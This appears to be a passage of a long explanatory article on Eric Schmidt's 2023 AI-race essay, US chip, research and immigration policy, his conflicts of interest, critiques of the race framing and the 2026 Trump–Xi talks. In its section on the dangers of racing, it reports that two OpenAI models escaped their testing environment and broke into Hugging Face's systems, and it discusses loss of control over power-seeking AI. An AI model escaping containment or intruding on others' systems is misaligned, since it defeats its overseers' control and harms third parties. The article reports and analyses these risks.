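| Help turning research into products | The act wrote a new NSF technology directorate into law and authorised $20 billion for it over five years. The commission had wanted $20 billion a year for a separate agency. |
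| A White House technology council | Schmidt said in 2023 that the problem was still unsolved. In 2025 Trump gave the investor David Sacks a White House post as adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. |
| Chip factories | The act provided $39 billion in manufacturing subsidies. The Taiwanese company TSMC began making advanced chips in Arizona, and in 2025 the government turned Intel's remaining grants into a stake of about 10%. |
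| Easier skilled immigration | Negotiators dropped a green-card exemption for science PhDs from the act. In September 2025 Trump set a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers. |
| More radio spectrum | Congress let the government's power to auction spectrum lapse in March 2023. It restored the power in July 2025 and ordered new auctions. |
| Faster procurement and cheap drones | The Pentagon's Replicator programme, announced in August 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years and delivered hundreds. In 2025 the Pentagon loosened its rules for buying small drones and planned about $1 billion of purchases. |

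Factory subsidies were more secure than research funding because the CHIPS and Science Act appropriated money for the subsidies but only authorised the science budgets. An authorisation sets a target, and an agency receives nothing until Congress passes a separate appropriation, so the NSF had to compete for its money each year. By fiscal 2026 it was getting about half of the authorised sum.

Immigration policy moved in the opposite direction from what Schmidt advised, even though his advice had support in both parties. At the May hearing, the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, quoted a Republican task force that wanted the United States to keep attracting the world's best scientists and engineers, and Schmidt agreed with it.

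The Pentagon took up the essay's request for cheap drones more visibly than any other, but this is poor evidence of the essay's influence because military planners were all watching the same war in Ukraine. Spending on military AI also rose. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's AI budget request grew from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. That was still far below the $8 billion a year that the commission had wanted by 2025.

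### Trump's plan and the H200

The second Trump administration continued to describe AI as a race but changed the strategy. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by saying the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. According to Transformer, the plan calls for removing regulatory barriers, building AI infrastructure faster, discouraging state AI laws and buying more AI for the government, especially the Pentagon.

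Much of this suited Schmidt, who had wanted faster military adoption since his time at the commission. Three months before the plan appeared, he told the House energy committee that AI and energy were "two inextricably linked imperatives" (Schmidt 2025, *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt*). The administration's larger departure from the essay was on public research. While preparing the plan, it asked Congress to cut the NSF to $3.9 billion, less than half its budget. Congress refused, but the request contradicted the essay's first demand. The plan also contained no proposals on skilled immigration.

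Officials spoke of winning through "diffusion", by which they meant exporting American chips, software and standards as widely as possible. Ding uses the word differently, for the spread of a technology through a country's own economy. Sacks said winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Schmidt had reasoned similarly when he warned that Chinese networks and platforms could give Beijing a hold over other countries.

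The administration then extended its sales argument to China. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 was one generation behind Nvidia's best chips, which it still could not sell in China. But the H200 was far more powerful than any chip Nvidia could sell there under the earlier rules. Sacks had argued that it was better to have Chinese AI run on American chips than to give China a reason to build its own. Nvidia, which would gain the sales, had argued the same.

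The H200 decision broke with the position Schmidt took in May 2023, when he told Congress that the restrictions on hardware were working, and abandoned Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead. But it was closer to the commission's original advice, which had also allowed chip sales to China under conditions, though these did not include a share of the revenue. The decision did not change the controls on chipmaking machines.

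### Conflict-of-interest charges

Schmidt gave this advice while he had large investments in the industries it would help. Northrop reported in 2022 that he still held about $5.3 billion of stock in Alphabet, Google's parent company. In *Witness Disclosure Requirement* (Schmidt, 2023), a form he filed before the May 2023 hearing, he wrote that he had "numerous investments" and listed posts as a director, officer or adviser at companies including SandboxAQ, which works on AI and quantum technology, and Rebellion Defense, which makes military AI.

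The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, sued the AI commission for its records. The lawsuit forced the commission to hold public meetings and release thousands of pages. EPIC (2021) reported that Schmidt's ethics disclosure to the commission was 38 pages long, when such forms are usually a dozen at most. John Davisson, EPIC's director of litigation, told Northrop that one person "who has a vested interest" should not control so much of federal AI policy.

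A spokesperson for Schmidt replied that he had answered calls to serve from Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden, and that his charitable work was non-partisan and complied with all legal and ethical requirements. The reply did not address Davisson's complaint that the rules let an investor have so much say. Northrop found no evidence that Google got preferential treatment in contracts because of Schmidt.

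Politico reported in March 2022 that Schmidt's money was indirectly paying staff at OSTP. Senator Grassley (2023), a Republican, described the arrangement in a letter asking the office for its records. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets outside employers lend people to federal agencies and keep paying them. Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic company, could not do this itself because it was not a non-profit, so it gave money to a programme at the Federation of American Scientists, which placed and paid the fellows. Politico later reported that Schmidt had helped fund the salaries of more than two dozen officials this way.

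The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, counted at least 24 fellows across the government in *Eric Schmidt's Expanding Influence Apparatus* (2022) and accused Schmidt of installing allies. It documented close ties to Schmidt for about five people, including the two at OSTP in Politico's first report, but for most of the others the link was that Schmidt helped pay for the programme.

In its *Statement on Science Funding* (2022), Schmidt Futures denied any undue influence. It said that it was one of 20 contributors, that a neutral party administered the fund, and that it had no control over appointments or policies. It added that philanthropies had helped staff the science office for more than 25 years.

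According to Politico, as cited by Grassley, an OSTP official wrote in an August 2021 email that the Energy Department had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for Marc Aidinoff, a former adviser to Biden. Aidinoff spent six weeks on a fellowship and then became OSTP's acting chief of staff. The email suggests that officials could match Schmidt's money to a named person, which is hard to reconcile with the account of a neutral pool. It does not show that Schmidt chose Aidinoff or that Aidinoff did anything for Schmidt in return.

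The last charges concern China. Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China’s AI Industry* (2024) found that in 2019 a foundation Schmidt controls with his wife put nearly $17 million into a fund linked to Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity firm with many AI holdings. Schmidt was chairing the commission at the time, and its final report later described Hillhouse as a "$60 billion behemoth" in a passage about Chinese competition.

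The group also obtained emails from September 2019 in which a Schmidt Futures employee asked commission staff to suggest people Schmidt might meet in China "in a personal capacity". A commission research director agreed to help. That November, Schmidt dined in Beijing with Kai-Fu Lee, an investor in Chinese AI who once ran Google's business in China. He also met Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, and told her that the United States should treat China as a competitor, not an enemy.

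SCSP declined to comment to the Tech Transparency Project, and Schmidt Futures did not respond. The emails raise a question about the use of government staff for private purposes, though they do not show whom the staff suggested. The investment was less than 0.1% of Schmidt's fortune, which Northrop put at about $20 billion.

The China investment is also weak evidence that Schmidt warned about China for profit, since the restrictions he praised would tend to hurt Chinese AI companies. His American holdings are a more plausible source of bias, because more public money for AI research and faster Pentagon buying would help companies like Rebellion Defense whether or not the essay was right about China. Schmidt later acquired a direct interest in drones through his company Swift Beat, which agreed in 2025 to supply large numbers of them to Ukraine.

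## The dispute over the race and Schmidt's changes of position, 2023–2026

Some critics go beyond the complaint that Schmidt stood to gain from his own advice and argue that portraying AI development as a US–China race serves the companies building AI. Others say that this portrayal misreads China, or that racing is dangerous whoever wins. Most of them were responding to the general idea rather than to Schmidt's essay, but from 2025 he began to accept parts of their arguments.

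### Who gains from talk of a race

In April 2023, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argued that companies used the Chinese threat to resist antitrust and privacy laws and to win public money. The institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) names Schmidt as the chair of SCSP and criticises that organisation, but its main text does not mention his essay.

Its antitrust evidence includes notes that Mark Zuckerberg prepared for a congressional hearing, which a photographer captured. In them he warned that breaking up Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple and Google argued that antitrust bills in the House threatened national security. Twelve former senior defence officials made a similar argument in a letter, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations linked to or funded by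 big technology companies. On privacy, the US Chamber of Commerce warned that a federal data law could handicap American firms in the race. AI Now answered that American firms were not facing unregulated rivals, because China was tightening its own data laws and had taken antitrust action against Alibaba and Tencent.

The institute gave Schmidt's commission some credit for warning that a few large firms dominated AI, but it doubted the remedies. For example, a proposed national computing service for researchers would probably rent its capacity from the same firms.

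Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues extended the argument in *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), and one of them summarised it for Transformer. The Transformer article lists Schmidt and SCSP among those who shaped the Biden administration's thinking, but does not discuss "Innovation Power". In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website saying that a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes similar language from Google and Anthropic. According to the New Yorker, OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding.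 One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

The best reply is that a claim can be both profitable and true. Companies that talk about the race also disagree on what to do about it. Nvidia lost sales to the chip controls and campaigned against them, while Anthropic wanted them tighter. The objection is therefore stronger against particular uses of the China argument than against the argument itself. Anyone who cites China to oppose a safety-testing bill should have to show that the tests would slow American firms enough to matter. In his essay, Schmidt asked mainly for public money and faster procurement, so the complaint about subsidy applies to it more than the complaint about deregulation.

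### China's aims

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues that the stronger versions of the race narrative come almost entirely from the West, and that the companies racing to AGI are mostly American and competing with each other.

Chinese policy documents give this view some support. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). It aims to spread AI through industry, strengthen the economy and cope with demographic change. The top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which is close to Ding's account of general-purpose technologies. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but Transformer considers the wording noncommittal. Transformer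 adds that the government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a state project to build AGI on the American model would need.

Chinese companies have more ambitious goals than these documents set out. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. Transformer points out that they have spent little on it: Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

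Low spending could reflect a lack of interest or of means. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that Chinese laboratories have too few advanced chips and too little capital to put everything into scaling. Schmidt similarly argued at the All-In Summit, a technology conference, in September 2025 that American chip restrictions had held back China's pursuit of AGI, according to *'Major Geopolitical Issue'*. If so, China might start racing once it had the chips.

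The plans are good evidence that Beijing's priority is diffusion, but they cannot rule out a secret programme or a change of mind. They also do not settle how worried the United States should be, because a model built to automate factories may be useful for cyberattacks or weapons design.

### The dangers of racing

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) states the third objection most fully. It cites a paper on superintelligence that Schmidt co-wrote in 2025, but not the 2023 essay, and describes three risks.

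The risk of losing is by itself a weak reason for the United States not to compete, since a country that stays out of a race cannot win it. The reason is stronger when combined with the view that China is not yet racing, because American talk of dominance could then provoke China into starting.

An AI race could also lead to war. Faster military AI leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis and may tempt a weaker nuclear power to automate its launch decisions. AI capabilities are harder for inspectors to measure than missile stockpiles, so each side might overestimate its chances of winning. A country might also strike early if it feared its rival was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Taiwan adds to the risk because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

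Finally, people could lose control of the AI itself. Developers cannot yet be sure that an advanced system has the goals they intended. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would leave less time for research on this problem, encourage secrecy and make cooperation on safety harder. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40% of AI researchers thought power-seeking AI had at least an even chance of emerging by 2043. The worry became more concrete in July 2026. According to Sebastian Mallaby, host of the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*, two OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to work out what had happened.

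Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known reply in 2024. He argued that a country with a comfortable lead could use some of that lead to work on safety, while a country in a close contest could not. Rendall and colleagues answer that this argument assumes China would watch the United States approach superintelligence without attacking, and that Washington would choose to slow down once ahead. The second assumption is harder to defend, because a government that believes the winner takes everything has little reason to give up any of its lead. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing safety research even without a treaty. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

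Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, doubts that the race will have a winner. His *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), published like Schmidt's essay in *Foreign Affairs*, responds to the Trump administration's action plan. It divides the competition into several domains, including the best models, computing power, global technical standards, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one does not automatically bring a lead in the others. Kahl thinks the most likely result is "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", with American firms ahead in advanced services and Chinese firms ahead in cheap models and physical machines. His argument depends on AI improving steadily. If one country's systems began to improve themselves very quickly, a lead in models might bring leads in robotics and manufacturing too.

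### Schmidt from 2024 to 2026

In November 2024 Schmidt told a Harvard audience that the United States was falling behind China in AI. Mao and Patel (2024) noted in the *Harvard Crimson* that a year earlier he had told the same forum that the United States was ahead. Also in November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first.

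The recommendation followed naturally from Schmidt's 2023 argument, but he opposed it. In March 2025 he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. Nolan (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*, reported that they warned such a project could backfire.

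They reasoned that rivals would fear a country close to superintelligence, because it might dominate them or lose control of what it had built. Either fear would give a rival reason to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, by bombing data centres. If both sides expected this, neither would try for dominance. The three called this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

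Deterrence of this kind needs a line that both sides can see and an attack that would work. Rendall and colleagues doubt both conditions because states have trouble judging each other's AI, cyberattacks might not stop a programme, and leaders might not risk nuclear war over research that looks harmless. They grant that a government might take the risk if it could see a rival's AI improving explosively.

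Schmidt's advice had changed more than his premise, which was that the first country to reach superintelligence would gain a huge advantage. He had argued this in 2023, and sabotage is worth the danger only if it is true. He used the same premise in June 2025 at SCSP's AI+ Expo in Washington, according to *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt’s AI Expo serves up visions of war* (Goldman, 2025). He imagined a competitor only six months behind the United States. If progress became fast enough, the competitor would never catch up and would have to consider bombing American data centres.

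In August he moved away from this view. He and Selina Xu argued in the *New York Times* that Silicon Valley was too fixated on AGI and should pay more attention to using the AI that already existed. In December, *How the U.S. Can Win the AI Race* (Schmidt, 2025) described "multiple overlapping contests". American firms were leading the push for AGI, while China was aiming for 90% AI integration across key sectors by 2030. Open models, which anyone can download and adapt, were also competing with closed ones. Schmidt still thought AGI could shift the balance of power, but his greatest fear was now that America would win at the frontier while "still losing the AI era".

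Schmidt's 2026 remarks are easy to misdate because videos and reports of them circulated for weeks. He gave the most detailed version at an SCSP forum held on 7–8 May, according to SCSP's *The Countdown is On*. In the transcript, Sozai's *Dr. Eric Schmidt*, he said that he had strongly supported the chip controls and that they had worked, but that the policy was "largely beginning to not work". He said Chinese engineers had used new software to get nearly top-level results from much weaker chips. He put China within six months of the United States and disliked that nobody controlled its open models.

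A video of this talk spread in China in late June. IT之家's *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源：不受我们控制，我很不喜欢* (2026) confirmed that it was genuine and from May, but mistakenly called the third AI+ Expo the second. A Ukrainian report on 1 July, ZN.ua's *«Китай у ШІ відстає від нас лише на пів року»*, gave the same six-month figure from Schmidt's conversation with the economist Alan Blinder. The conversation took place at Princeton on 22 May, according to GCEPS (2026), the university centre that hosted it.

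On 22 October, at the Masters of Scale summit in San Francisco, Schmidt repeated the six-month estimate and predicted that most countries would use Chinese models. China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026) also reported him saying that the rivalry was not zero-sum and that China was not an enemy. China Daily is owned by the Chinese state and had an obvious reason to highlight those remarks, but they are believable because Schmidt had told Fu Ying much the same in Beijing in 2019.

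Schmidt kept the 2023 essay's core view that technology decides the rivalry and that government, industry and universities should work together to win it. He also remained interested in self-improving AI, which he discussed in a March 2026 interview (The Singju Post, 2026). But he lost confidence in the chip controls and stopped treating AGI as the main prize. Diffusion, which had been one part of his definition of innovation power, became at least as important to him as invention.

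### Would the first country to AGI win?

Schmidt's nuclear comparison from 2023 supports his claim less than it seems to. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years, and Soviet spies helped to end it. The monopoly also did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin and tightening its hold on Eastern Europe.

Unlike the bomb, AI might speed up its own improvement, but rivals can copy it more easily, especially when companies release their models openly. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage would make any lead short-lived, and the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. New designs would still have to pass through procurement and production before they changed the military balance.

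How much a lead matters also depends on how fast AI is improving. If the ability of each country's best AI doubles every year, a follower six months behind has about 71% of the leader's ability. If it doubles every four months, the same delay leaves the follower with only 35%. Schmidt used this reasoning in his June 2025 scenario, and by May 2026 he thought the real gap had reached the six months he had imagined. Even so, the leader would have only those six months to turn its advantage into weapons or economic power before the follower reached the same level.

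Schmidt's own estimates of the gap have not followed a steady path:

| Date of estimate | Schmidt's view |
|---|---|
| Early 2023 | The United States leads overall, and China leads in some fields |
| November 2024 | The United States is falling behind |
| About May 2025, as he recalled a year later | China is one to two years behind |
| May 2026 | China is within six months |
| October 2026 | China is about six months behind |

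Schmidt attributed the May 2026 figure to "the most recent analysis" without naming it. The figure is plausible, since Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. But if that average is right, much of the rapid catch-up he described appeared only because an earlier estimate of the gap was too high. Comparisons of released models also leave out systems that companies keep for their own use.

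The gap in computing power is much larger. Kahl wrote in January that American firms controlled about 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about 10%. He thought the best models from the two countries were already nearly equal at many everyday jobs, such as translating documents or writing routine code.

These figures help explain why the chip controls have had mixed results. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) concludes that they raised the cost and uncertainty of AI development in China, while Chinese firms responded with more efficient models and better software. The controls have not kept Chinese models far behind, but they have probably limited how many large models Chinese firms can train and how many customers they can serve. Those limits matter more as AI agents take on longer tasks. Trump's decision to allow H200 sales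 loosens them and makes it harder to tell whether later Chinese progress came more from ingenuity or from American chips.

China appears to lead in everyday use of AI. In his December essay, Schmidt cited a 2025 poll by the public relations firm Edelman in which 60% of Chinese employees said they used AI at least weekly, compared with 37% of American workers. The poll measures self-reported use, so it is only rough evidence about productivity. But it fits the strategies that JPMorganChase describes, with the United States betting on the most advanced models and China on wide deployment.

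On this evidence, the first country to reach AGI would probably gain a large advantage, but that advantage would last only if its AI improved itself very quickly, rivals copied little of it and no sabotage succeeded. Nobody has shown that all three conditions would hold.

### The Trump–Xi talks of autumn 2026

Earlier in 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard, but by the autumn he was describing agreements with China.

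Trump and Xi met in September, after weeks of what Hendrix's *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) described as "a frenzy of headlines about AI safety". Washington then announced regular talks on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account said AI should stay "always under human control". Bessent added that both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision made with AI, but Voice of America reported that this promise appeared in none of the written statements.

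In 2021, Schmidt's commission had asked for a regular dialogue with Beijing, so the September agreement delivered something he had long wanted. The agreement also fits the advice of Gina Raimondo, who ran the Commerce Department when it imposed the chip controls. In *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI* (2026), she argued for beating China on the technology while working with it on the risks.

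The talks show that the two governments can discuss shared dangers despite their rivalry, but they are much weaker evidence that either would accept a limit on its own AI. An incident channel does not reduce either side's capability, and the leaders announced no way to check whether a military decision had involved a human. In his May talk, Schmidt had said that a stricter agreement would be difficult because each side would gain a significant advantage by secretly breaking it and running ahead. He compared the problem to that of OPEC, whose members are often tempted to pump more oil than they have agreed to.
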